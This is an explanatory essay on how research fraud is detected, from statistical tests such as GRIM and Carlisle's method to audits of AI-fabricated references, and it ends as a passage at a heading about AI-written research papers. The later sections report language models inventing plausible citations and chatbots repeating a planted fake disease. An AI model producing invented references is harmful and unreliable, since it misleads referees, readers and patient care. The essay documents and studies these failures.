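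Twenty-three journal editors then asked Fujii's past and present institutions to vouch for his work. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists ran an inquiry and concluded that he had faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011 (Dyer, 2012, *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*). He had invented the entire study in 126 of them, according to Popular Science's *Japanese Anesthesiologist Completely Faked 172 Papers* (2012). The inquiry could vouch for only three papers and could not decide about 37. The University of Tsukuba (2013) confirmed that some experiments behind one group of papers had taken place, but had too little data to tell whether Fujii had done them as he described.

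Journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers, citing the statistical evidence and his institutions' failure to confirm that the data were sound, as in one *Notice of formal retraction of article by Dr Y. Fujii*. His work was unusually easy to test because he had published so many similar trials that critics could analyze them together. They would have much less data to test if a fabricator had published only one or two papers.

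### An average that cannot exist

A simpler test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers called GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), needs only an average and the number of people it was calculated from. It works when every answer is a whole number, such as a rating from 1 to 7, because the average must then equal a whole-number total divided by the number of people.

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 5.19. Rounded to two decimal places, the average would be 5.18 if the ratings added up to 145 and 5.21 if they added up to 146. No whole number lies between those totals, so 28 people cannot produce an average of 5.19.

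In an average over 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur. An author who made up the decimals at random would choose an impossible ending 72% of the time, and three invented averages would all pass only about 2% of the time. The test gets weaker as samples grow, because with 100 people or more, every two-decimal average is possible.

An impossible average often has an innocent explanation. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the other 27 ratings could add up to 140, for an average of 5.19 after rounding. Authors may also have averaged several questions or recorded ages in fractions of a year. The checker needs to rule out these possibilities before suspecting anyone.

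A fabricator can defeat the GRIM test by inventing the individual answers and letting a computer calculate the averages. Stapel gave his co-authors finished data files to analyse, so GRIM would probably have been little use against him. Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* points out that the test also doesn't suit most of the trials Carlisle checks, because heights and weights don't have to be whole numbers.

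### Groups that are too alike

Carlisle's method uses the table in most trial reports that describes the patients before treatment. Because randomisation assigns patients to groups by chance, the groups should differ slightly in characteristics such as age and weight. Statisticians can calculate how large those differences usually are. Much larger differences suggest that something went wrong with the randomisation or the reporting, while much smaller ones suggest that somebody made the groups match.

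When a trial randomly allocates patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years into two groups of 50, the groups' average ages will typically differ by a year or two. The difference will be larger than about six and a half weeks in 95% of such allocations, so a reported difference of exactly that size has a p-value of 0.95. That alone is not evidence of fabrication, because one honest comparison in 20 will be at least as close.

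Now suppose the paper reports five unrelated measurements, and all five comparisons have a probability of 0.95. Carlisle combines such results with a formula named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer. Each probability is first converted into a *z* value, its position on the standard bell curve. For 0.95 this is 1.645, because 95% of the curve lies below that point. The formula adds the *z* values and divides by the square root of how many there are:

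*z* = (1.645 + 1.645 + 1.645 + 1.645 + 1.645) / √5 ≈ 3.68.

Chance would produce a value that high about once in 8,500 trials, so the five results together are a good reason to ask for the data, even though each means nothing on its own.

The formula assumes that the measurements are independent, which they often aren't. Tall people tend to be heavier, so two groups that match closely in height are more likely to match in weight. If the five *z* values in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the combined value would fall to about 2.1, which chance would produce roughly once in 60 trials. A checker who ignored the correlation would calculate that the coincidence was about 140 times rarer than it was.

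Rounding also causes false alarms. If average ages in the example trial were rounded to whole years, honest groups would show the same average about 20% of the time, and a checker might wrongly treat them as perfectly equal. Carlisle deals with this by simulating many random trials and rounding their results to the same precision as the published ones. When he and others recalculated Fujii's results in this way, the number of trials with a probability below one in 100,000 fell from 24 to 12, but Fujii's trials as a group still looked nothing like other people's.

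Skewed measurements cause a different error. If most patients have low values for some blood test and a few have very high ones, the averages of small groups don't follow a bell curve, and the calculated probabilities can be wrong. Some researchers also balance their groups for age or sex, a legitimate method that makes the groups more alike than chance would.

### Five thousand published trials

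Carlisle next applied the test to trials that nobody had complained about. In 2017 he reported on more than 5,000 trials from eight journals, six of them in anaesthesia. He used a threshold of one in 10,000, according to Retraction Watch's *Two in 100 clinical trials in eight major journals* (2017). About one trial should have fallen beyond that threshold by chance, but he found 90.

Chance can't account for 90 trials, though honest mistakes and the sources of false alarm just described may account for many of them. By July 2019 journals had retracted at least 10 of the trials and corrected six. The most famous was a trial of the Mediterranean diet in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a probability below one in 10²¹. Nobody suggested fraud; the researchers had assigned some people to groups incorrectly, and after removing the faulty data they republished the paper with similar conclusions.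 A tiny probability is therefore good evidence that the randomisation did not happen as described, but not that somebody invented the data.

Some editors thought Carlisle had treated the authors unfairly. *Anesthesiology* had published 12 of the suspect papers, and its editor, Evan Kharasch, wrote with a colleague that Carlisle's article was "ethically questionable", partly because the test could flag sound papers. An editorial accompanying the article had made matters worse by referring to "miscreants", although Carlisle was careful not to say what had caused each anomaly. Scientific American reports that *Anesthesiology* later corrected one of the 12 papers, whose authors had lost the original data. Kharasch's objection is strong against publishing a list of names, but much weaker against using the test privately to decide whose data to request, as the *New England Journal* now does.

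The test also misses a great deal. Carlisle's survey included 72 already retracted trials, and the threshold caught only eight, seven of which were Fujii's. Journals may have retracted some of the others for reasons unrelated to these tables, but the test can only detect invented averages if they are statistically implausible.

### What the patient data revealed

Carlisle was also an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, so he could ask for individual patient data, the records behind a trial, usually a spreadsheet with a line for each patient. For *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020), he examined all 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had individual patient data (44%) and in six of the other 373 (2%).

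He called a trial a "zombie" if its data were so bad that a journal would have retracted it. He found 40 zombies among the trials with patient data and three among the rest.

A typical spreadsheet contained about 4,600 cells, while a typical paper printed about ten numbers describing the patients before treatment. Carlisle coloured the cells to show repeated values, sorted the rows in different ways and examined the digits after the decimal point. In many spreadsheets he found blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another or further down the same column. An invented table of averages may look fine, but inventing several thousand cells takes a lot of work, and people who copy and paste to save time leave repetitions in the data.

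A few fabrications could be detected from the published paper alone. One paper reported 32 percentages based on counts of patients, and every count was even. If odd and even counts are equally likely, the chance of that is about one in four billion. Most fabrications were less obvious. Carlisle's test of the published averages gave unremarkable results for 84% of the trials in which he found false data.

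### How far to trust the 44%

The comparison between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect of having the data, because Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019 he requested spreadsheets only when something made him suspicious, such as an author's history or an incredible result. After that the journal requested them routinely from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most papers: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also requested them for trials it had provisionally accepted.

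The change of policy allows a better comparison, since the same man examined the trials before and after it.

| | February 2017 to March 2019 | March 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Trials with patient data | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| Trials with false data found | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |
| Zombies | 8 (3%) | 35 (17%) |

If 29% of the earlier trials also contained false data, there were about 90 such trials among the 314, and Carlisle found 12 of them. He had spent years hunting for fraud and read every submission with that in mind, yet he probably caught about one in eight. The mix of submissions may have changed between the two periods, and he may have become better at detecting fraud, but neither is likely to explain a sevenfold rise in the rate at which he found false data.

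His suspicions were also a poor guide. Half of the 16 spreadsheets from the earlier period, when he made most requests on suspicion, contained false data, compared with 43% of the 137 from the later period, when most requests were routine. Even when he was suspicious, he found little false data with only the manuscript, but he found a great deal once he had the spreadsheets. This is strong evidence that lack of access to data limits detection more than lack of vigilance does.

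The labels are less certain. Carlisle wrote that his paper's most important problem was that it recorded his opinion. Nobody else judged the trials independently, and he knew who had written them and where. He counted incorrect calculations as false data, so a trial in the 44% may have contained only a mistake. He also wondered whether he had looked harder at trials from China and Egypt because he expected to find more false data there.

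False data were apparently common everywhere. In the last year of the study, he found them in 44% of the 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries and in about 40% of the 29 from elsewhere. The fatal problems came mostly from the seven countries, where he called 34 of the 108 trials zombies, compared with one of the 29 from elsewhere. Part of this difference may come from how the trials were chosen, because papers that the journal had provisionally accepted had already impressed its editors.

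John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, thought the figures for the 153 trials were probably too low. In an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (2020), he argued that Carlisle had caught only clumsy fabricators who pasted blocks of numbers or reported nothing but even counts, and that more skilful ones would have passed. He also pointed out that readers of a shared spreadsheet see only the final version, not how often somebody changed it or how the trial was run.

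The estimate in Ioannidis's title, hundreds of thousands of zombie trials, is much weaker. He multiplied the number of trials registered in each of the seven countries by that country's share of false trials, which gave a total of almost 90,000 false trials, including about 50,000 zombies. He reached hundreds of thousands by assuming that most trials in these countries were never registered. He acknowledged that the sample was biased and the estimates uncertain, but some of the shares come from very few trials. For Egypt he had seven spreadsheets, all with false data, so he in effect counted every registered Egyptian trial as false. For Iran he had four spreadsheets, all from trials submitted to one British anaesthesia journal.

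In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) looked for ways to recognise the bad trials without their data. They examined 209 of the trials submitted after the change of policy, including 35 that the journal had judged bad enough to retract. The 35 had fewer authors (a median of five, compared with seven). All 35 came from single hospitals or centres, but so did 97% of the other trials. They were registered in advance about as often as the others. On a standard checklist for bias, they were less likely to be rated high-risk than trials with milder problems. None of these features could reliably separate them from sound trials.

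All 35 had patient data available. Bramley and colleagues used the journal's original judgements, however, and did not check the spreadsheets again. A trial without a spreadsheet was unlikely to have been given the label, so the study can't independently confirm Carlisle's results.

### Asking for the spreadsheet

Between June 2023 and February 2024, *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for every trial it sent to referees. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that authors supplied the data for 59 of the 68 trials (87%), although most of the manuscripts hadn't mentioned sharing it. Far fewer supplied their statistical code. Editors have often assumed that authors would refuse such requests, but authors have more reason to please an editor who is still deciding on their paper than a stranger who writes to them after publication.

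In six cases, authors found errors in their own papers after receiving the request, before anyone at the journal had examined a spreadsheet. One group withdrew its paper without sending any data. It may have had something to hide or may have found a less demanding journal. Bramley did not check whether the data agreed with the papers, so the 87% shows only that most authors will send a spreadsheet when asked.

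Checking raw data takes longer than requesting it. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on an average spreadsheet. For 153 trials, that comes to about 460 hours, or seven hours for each trial in which he found false data. That is a lot of work for a volunteer referee but a modest amount for a journal, which could pay a part-time analyst to do it, as Carlisle suggests.

Even with the raw data, Carlisle sometimes found problems only when he opened a spreadsheet for the second or third time. In one trial he overlooked repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. He edited another trial through five revisions, and *Anaesthesia* published it before requesting the spreadsheet. He spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet's 536 rows and found the copied blocks only when he sorted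 the patients by age, height and weight.

Authors can also change the data. In 2012 a South Korean group sent *Anesthesia & Analgesia* a trial about when to insert breathing tubes. Carlisle found that the patient data did not match the reported averages, and the journal rejected the paper. The group then sent it to *Anaesthesia* with different patient data, unaware that Carlisle would see it there too. He recognised it, and that journal also rejected it. A few months later the *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* published the paper, then retracted it in 2017 after Carlisle told its editor about the earlier submissions. Confidentiality rules make it difficult to warn other journals before publication. At least 24 of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* in which he found false data were eventually published, three of them in *Anaesthesia* itself.

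### Duplicated photographs

In laboratory biology, some of the raw data appear in the paper. A Western blot is a test that shows proteins as dark bands, and authors print photographs of the bands as evidence. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, looked through the images in 20,621 papers that mentioned the test, published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, reported that 782 of the papers (3.8%) used the same image, or part of it, to represent different experiments.

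| Type of duplication | Papers |
|---|---|
| The same image used twice | 230 |
| An image shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 |
| Parts of an image copied or altered | 196 |

Anyone can paste the wrong file into a figure, so the first type may often be an honest mistake. Rotating an image or copying single bands takes more effort, and Bik and colleagues considered these types somewhat more likely to be misconduct. They also checked 2,425 other papers by some of the same authors and found duplications in 11%, nearly three times the original rate. The higher rate could reflect dishonesty or careless habits. Their method could not detect an invented image that appeared only once, or a real photograph with a false label.

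Bik found the duplications without special software, and referees had presumably seen most of the same images, which suggests that access to data is not all that matters. A referee following the argument glances at a photograph to see whether it supports the text, whereas Bik was looking only for repetition. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected the images in all its manuscripts before publication, had duplications in only 0.3% of its papers, compared with 12.4% at the worst journal. Its inspections probably explain much of the difference, though careless authors may also have avoided the journal.

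Other duplications can be found only by comparing papers. René Aquarius and colleagues in the Netherlands were reviewing animal studies of brain injury after a type of bleeding around the brain, and became suspicious because hundreds of drugs seemed to work in animals while doctors still had no effective treatment for patients. They inspected a random sample of 80 articles by eye, found duplicated images, and then checked all 608 articles in their review with Imagetwin, a program that compares images with a database of about 75 million others. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, reported problems in 243 of the articles (40%), nearly all of them involving images. They examined this one small field because its results looked wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about biology in general.

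In 133 of the articles, an image overlapped with one in a different article. A referee could not have found this overlap by examining the manuscript alone, just as nobody could have found most of Schön's repeated noise in a single paper. The American Society for Microbiology has since adopted Imagetwin for its own journals (*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, 2025). Journals have been slower to deal with articles they had already published. By the end of July 2025, they had retracted 19 of the 243 articles and corrected 55, and nine of the corrected articles still had problems.

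## AI-written text, images and references in reviewed papers, 2022 to 2026

Bik and Aquarius found suspect photographs by looking for repetition, but that method doesn't work when a program generates a new image for every experiment. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce fluent scientific text in seconds, and image generators can now imitate photographs taken through a microscope. Researchers have tested whether people can tell generated text and images from real ones, and have counted some of what gets published. Most of them counted fabricated references, because an outsider can check a reference without the authors' help.

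### Telling AI text and images from real ones

Catherine Gao and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They gave ChatGPT the titles of real medical papers and asked it to write abstracts, so the results were invented. Researchers who then read a mix of real and generated abstracts missed about a third of the generated ones and wrongly suspected 14% of the real ones, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*. This result is now mainly of historical interest because current models write considerably better.

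Rock-Torcivia also describes a study in which AI detectors that judge writing style misclassified more than half of the samples by non-native English speakers as AI-written. A journal that relied on such detectors would accuse many honest authors who write in English as a second language.

Jan Hartung and colleagues in Germany showed 816 students microscope images of stained tissue, some real and some AI-generated. Students who were new to such images classified 55% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Students who had experience with them classified 70% correctly. Both groups were students, although headlines called the second group experts, and a pathologist who looks at tissue every day might do better.

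Even 70% accuracy would be of little use to a journal. If 20 of 1,000 images are fabricated, as in the earlier example, and a referee judges both real and fabricated images correctly 70% of the time, the referee would flag 14 fabricated images and 294 real ones, so about 95% of the flagged images would be real.

In 2025, nanomaterials researchers published AI-generated microscope images in *Nature Nanotechnology* and warned that specialists could not reliably tell them from real ones. Papers in that field often depend on a few images of tiny particles. Asking authors for the original microscope file is probably a better check than studying the image more closely, although a determined fabricator could forge the file too.

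Gao's and Hartung's participants were looking for fakes, which referees don't normally do, so referees would presumably notice fewer. Recognising AI text also wouldn't show whether a paper is true, since many authors use a language model to correct the English in a report of real work.

### AI text in published papers

An analysis of more than a million papers and preprints (papers posted online before review) found signs of language model use in up to 22% of those in computer science. The signs were words such as "delve" and "intricate", which have become much more common since the models appeared. This method can estimate the share of AI-assisted text in a large collection, but it can't show that a particular author used AI.

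Other traces are more obvious. Guillaume Cabanac, who helped to count the SCIgen papers, has collected 1,054 examples of suspected undeclared AI use in academic literature since March 2024. Some papers contain the words "regenerate response", a button label in early versions of ChatGPT that somebody must have copied along with the answer. Where such a paper went through review, the authors, referees and editors all missed the phrase or ignored it. Authors who reread their text before submitting would have deleted the phrase, so these examples come from the most careless users.

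James Heathers, who co-invented the GRIM test, found about 200 papers on Google Scholar that reported patient data and shared the same mistakes, such as "Kolmogorovor" for "Kolmogorov". He suspects that a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to people who need publications, produced them as variants of a single paper. A referee who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect fraud from a misspelling.

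### One hundred references at NeurIPS

A language model that can't look up papers writes a reference as it writes anything else, by choosing words likely to follow the previous ones. It has processed a huge number of references, so the result has plausible authors, a suitable title and a real journal, whether or not the paper exists. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that when GPT-4o was asked for literature reviews on three mental disorders, 35 of its 176 references (19.9%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, probably because fewer papers exist on the last two.

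GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI text, looked for such references in papers accepted by the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported scanning 4,841 papers and listed 100 faulty references that the company's staff had confirmed. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in the text and 53 above the list, about 1% of those scanned in either case. At least three referees had reviewed each paper.

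Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by what was wrong with them.

| Main fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All details invented | 66 | A paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with an invented web address |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| A working identifier that leads to another paper | 4 | A paper on "few-shot learning" whose identifier belongs to different authors |
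| An unfinished template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| A plausible title that fits the field | 1 | A paper on GPT-2 credited to "Nanda", probably a real researcher |

Some of these should have been easy to catch. Anyone who read the reference list would have noticed "Firstname Lastname", so apparently nobody read it. The references with working identifiers are harder to catch, because a referee who clicks on one sees a real paper and may not compare the titles. Ansari found this problem in 33 of the references, including those where it was a secondary fault. In the mental health study, 21 of the 33 digital identifiers that GPT-4o supplied for fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles.

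Ansari assigned each reference a main category and a secondary category of deception, so the finding he emphasizes, that every reference combined several kinds, follows from his procedure. He also traced one fabricated reference to an earlier preprint and suggested that a model had learned it there. But the preprint has almost the same title as the NeurIPS paper and appears to be a draft of it, in which case the authors kept their own mistake.

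The count also needs some caution because GPTZero, the company that produced it, profits from concern about AI text. But GPTZero published every reference it counted with a note on the fault, so others can check them. Some of the cited works do exist, and a person could have made certain mistakes without AI. For example, one reference lists a famous paper's authors with another paper's title, which can happen when somebody pastes the wrong line. A scan of papers from before ChatGPT would show how common such mistakes used to be.

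Authors can also revise their papers after acceptance, so the referees may never have seen some of these references. Such revisions can't explain every case, because GPTZero found more than 50 others in manuscripts still under review for another AI conference, ICLR. Referees had given some of those manuscripts an average rating of 8 out of 10.

NeurIPS replied that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate the content of a paper. This is true of a proof or an experiment that doesn't depend on the cited work. But Shmatko and colleagues point out that the conference's own policy treats fabricated references as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. An author can't have read a paper that doesn't exist, so a reader who notices a fabricated reference has good reason to check the rest more carefully.

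### The audit of medical papers

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, became interested in fabricated references after an AI app he was using to polish a paper inserted one. He told CBS News that he was "mortified" and that the reference had got through several layers of review before an editor caught it (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*).

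In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, his group reported an audit of 2.5 million medical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains the method. The software looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the title on record with the cited title. If they differed, it searched four databases for the cited title and classed the reference as an ordinary error, or as fabricated if none of them had the title.

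The software could check 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them as fabricated. These appeared in 2,810 papers, 91% of which had only one or two. The worst example was a 2025 article on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. All 18 fitted the article's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors.

News reports often describe the rise as twelvefold, although the share of affected papers rose by less. The two figures measure different things.

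| | 2023 | End of 2025 | Early 2026 | Rise to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 | 56.9 | about 14-fold |
| Papers with at least one | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 (whole year) | 1 in 277 | about 10-fold |

The twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references and runs only to the end of 2025. That number grew faster than the number of affected papers because the average affected paper contained more of them, about 1.6 in early 2026, up from 1.1 in 2023. The tenfold rise is the relevant one for judging how likely a paper is to contain a fabricated reference.

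The letter doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, roughly when papers written with the new models would have started to appear, but Topaz's group also mentioned paper mills and changes in which journals the database covers.

Stronger evidence comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), which covers 111 million references from three preprint servers and a medical archive. Fabricated references were especially common in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance and in fields that had adopted AI quickly. They also disproportionately credited prominent scholars, which would make a reference look more trustworthy to a referee who recognised the name.

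### Physics, engineering and computing

In October 2026, Topaz's group published a similar audit of 500,000 papers in science and engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It covered 21.6 million references with a DOI, the permanent digital identifier publishers give to articles. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), the software flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026.

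Two experts checked a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated, so the true total among those flagged is probably closer to 970. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) points out that the audit can't establish that AI produced all of them. Many papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed, so some of that year's cases must have had other causes. Even if all the 2023 cases had other causes, that year's rate would account for only about a quarter of the 2026 rate.

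Physics had the highest rate, with 25.6 affected papers per 10,000, and chemistry the lowest, with 4.3. Computer science had 11.1, far below the roughly 100 per 10,000 (1%) that GPTZero found at NeurIPS. The audit skipped references without a DOI, which may explain much of the difference, because computer scientists often cite conference papers and preprints without giving one.

The same limitation probably makes both of Topaz's totals too low. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) searched for reference lists that named both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors of the same work. The commenter reported more than 300 suspicious articles, including one in materials science with at least nine fabricated references. The identifiers for those references did not link to anything, so the medical audit's method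 would have missed them even if the journal had been in its database.

Yin's estimate is far higher, at 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Even if all 111 million references in that study came from 2025, this would be about 13 per 10,000. Topaz's medical audit found about 1.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025, assuming the audit's average of 39 references per paper. Preprints don't explain the tenfold gap, because another of Topaz's studies found that preprints on the medical server medRxiv were only about twice as likely as journal articles to contain fabricated references. Topaz may have missed many fabricated references that lacked a usable identifier, or Yin may have counted real but obscure works that the databases don't list, so the total is much less certain than the trend.

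### From a reference to a retraction

Publishers have done little about the papers already in print. When Topaz's group finished its medical audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The few corrections and retractions were unrelated to the references, according to Rock-Torcivia. The affected papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which pool earlier studies and often shape treatment guidelines. Journals had retracted two of the 619 papers in the PNAS audit.

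PNAS itself had retracted an article for this reason in July 2026, nine months after publishing it. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the article, a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain, listed more than ten references, most of which could not be found in public databases. The article's two authors said they had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. They had also used AI to generate a figure, which the journal's rules prohibit.

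If the authors' explanation is right, they probably started with real papers and the software replaced them with invented ones. The claims in the commentary may therefore have had real support that no reader could find. It is also unclear how much this case shows about referees, because journals often print commentaries without outside review.

In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article by an American high school student who had used AI to find sources. In its notice, the journal reported evidence that somebody had manipulated the peer review, but it would not give details. This case is also weak evidence about referees, because the people who reviewed the article may not have been independent experts.

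Editors and researchers disagree about how severely journals should respond to fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the response should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz takes a similar view and thinks many authors with one or two fabricated references made an honest mistake.

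Resnik's position fits the purpose of a retraction better, since a sound experiment remains sound even if its introduction cites a non-existent survey. In a review article, however, the references are the evidence, and review articles had a 57% higher rate in the medical audit. Bauchner and Rivara have a stronger argument when they say that retractions would make authors check their references. A journal could get much of that effect by refusing to review a manuscript until its references have been verified.

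### A disease that did not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to know whether chatbots would repeat a medical falsehood planted online. She invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and in 2024 she posted two preprints about it under a fictitious author's name.

She made the hoax easy to recognise. "Mania" is a psychiatric term, so a doctor should have wondered why it appeared in the name of an eye disease. She invented the author's university, thanked somebody at Starfleet Academy from *Star Trek* in the acknowledgements, and stated in the text that the whole paper was made up. Even so, chatbots including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini soon described bixonimania to users as a real condition.

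Other researchers then cited one of the preprints in an article that treated the disease as real. The article passed peer review at the medical journal *Cureus*, which retracted it in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström had set out to test chatbots and misled the journal's referees by accident. One article can't show how often this happens, but nobody chose the journal or wrote the manuscript to embarrass the referees.

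Unlike the references at NeurIPS, this one led to a document that existed. A program that checks titles against databases would have passed it if the databases included the preprint. To detect the problem, somebody had to open the document and read a page or two. Apparently neither the authors nor the referees had done so, or they had not taken in what they read. Until the retraction, anyone who looked up the disease could find a reviewed article that seemed to confirm it.

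### Why nobody looks them up

A referee can usually expose a fabricated reference in a minute or two with a search engine, whereas most of the fabrications in earlier cases were undetectable without raw data or a second paper for comparison. CIDRAP quotes Topaz's group as saying that about one in four references in medical journals contains some error, which confirms that checking references is not a standard part of review.

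False references get through mainly because nobody has the task of checking for them. Referees assume that authors have read the works they cite. Co-authors assume that whoever added a reference checked it, much as Darsee's co-authors left the patients' records to him. Editors ask referees about the methods and conclusions, and the staff who prepare an article for printing mostly check the format of references. Each can reasonably think somebody else is better placed to notice a false one.

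A referee who looked up every reference would rarely find anything. The papers in the medical audit had about 39 checkable references each. At a rate of one affected paper in 277, a referee would have to look up roughly 10,800 references, on average, to find one affected paper. At two minutes each, this would take 360 hours, or about ten times as long at the 2023 rate.

Spot checks take less work and would expose the worst papers, in which an author relied heavily on AI, but they would usually miss a single fabricated reference. Three references chosen at random from the urinary surgery article would include at least one fabrication 95% of the time. In a paper with one fabrication among 39 references, the same check would find it only 8% of the time.

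Some referees catch fabricated references. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article wrote that they now encounter them every week when refereeing and keep a private list of authors and journals they no longer trust. Such catches don't appear in the audits, which cover only papers already public. Topaz found 37.2 affected papers per 10,000 medRxiv preprints and 16.4 per 10,000 journal articles, according to Business News This Week. Journals may have removed some of the references, but the two groups contain different papers by different authors, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review. Yin concluded that journals and preprint servers catch only a fraction of fabricated references.

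### Leaving the lookup to software

Computers can easily compare titles with a database, a task that people find tedious. In the PNAS audit, the experts' check suggests that about 160 of the 1,135 flags were wrong. That is roughly one false alarm for every 134,000 references examined, so most flags were correct even though fabricated references were very rare. A referee who judged manuscripts by suspicion could not match that false alarm rate. The detection rate is less certain, because checking the flagged references does not show how many fabrications the software missed.

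Many publishers now screen references automatically, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln*. 李 and 梅 report that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already did this and had not yet found a fabricated reference in any paper they had published. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with suspect references to the authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect. Returning a manuscript gives an honest author the chance to explain.

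Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers wholly invented references the easy part of the problem and worries more about AI-generated references to real papers that don't support the claim or that give a biased selection of the evidence. He told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect them". A database lookup can confirm that a paper exists, but somebody still has to read it to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

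## Checking research done by AI systems, 2024 to 2026

Most of the papers with invented references had human authors who used AI for part of the writing. Since 2024, several groups have built systems that carry out a whole research project, from idea to finished manuscript. Nearly all of these systems work on machine learning, where an experiment consists of running code. A referee of such a manuscript has the same difficulty as Schön's or Stapel's referees, but a complete record of the work can exist because a computer did it.

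### Three AI papers at a workshop

The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It proposes ideas, searches for earlier work, writes and runs code, plots the results and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission.

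The workshop's referees judged 43 papers, knowing that some came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept", and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Yamada's team had decided in advance to withdraw every AI paper. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

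This workshop's standard for acceptance was fairly low: it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. According to DW, Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, told the Science Media Center Germany that not all scientists regard such a paper as truly peer-reviewed. Three papers are also too few to compare the system with human authors. If all three had been average submissions, the workshop would still have rejected at least two of them about 22% of the time.

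People chose the three papers, so one success in three isn't the system's success rate either. Yamada's team filtered the output at every stage and picked manuscripts that fitted the topic, were correctly formatted and rested on code that ran and did what the paper described. Someone less careful could submit more papers. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, estimated that a passable paper takes 15 hours and costs about $140 (Scientific American, *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*). Ten such papers would cost about $1,400, and if each had a one in three chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 98% of the time.

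The acceptance shows very little about whether the paper's findings were sound. The workshop was looking for interesting negative results, and the accepted paper reported one. A method can fail because the idea is bad or because the code has a bug, and the reported results look the same in either case. Only someone who reads the code can tell which happened. Yamada and colleagues list faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. Their own team reviewed the three papers and thought one was good enough for the workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

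### The original authors as referees

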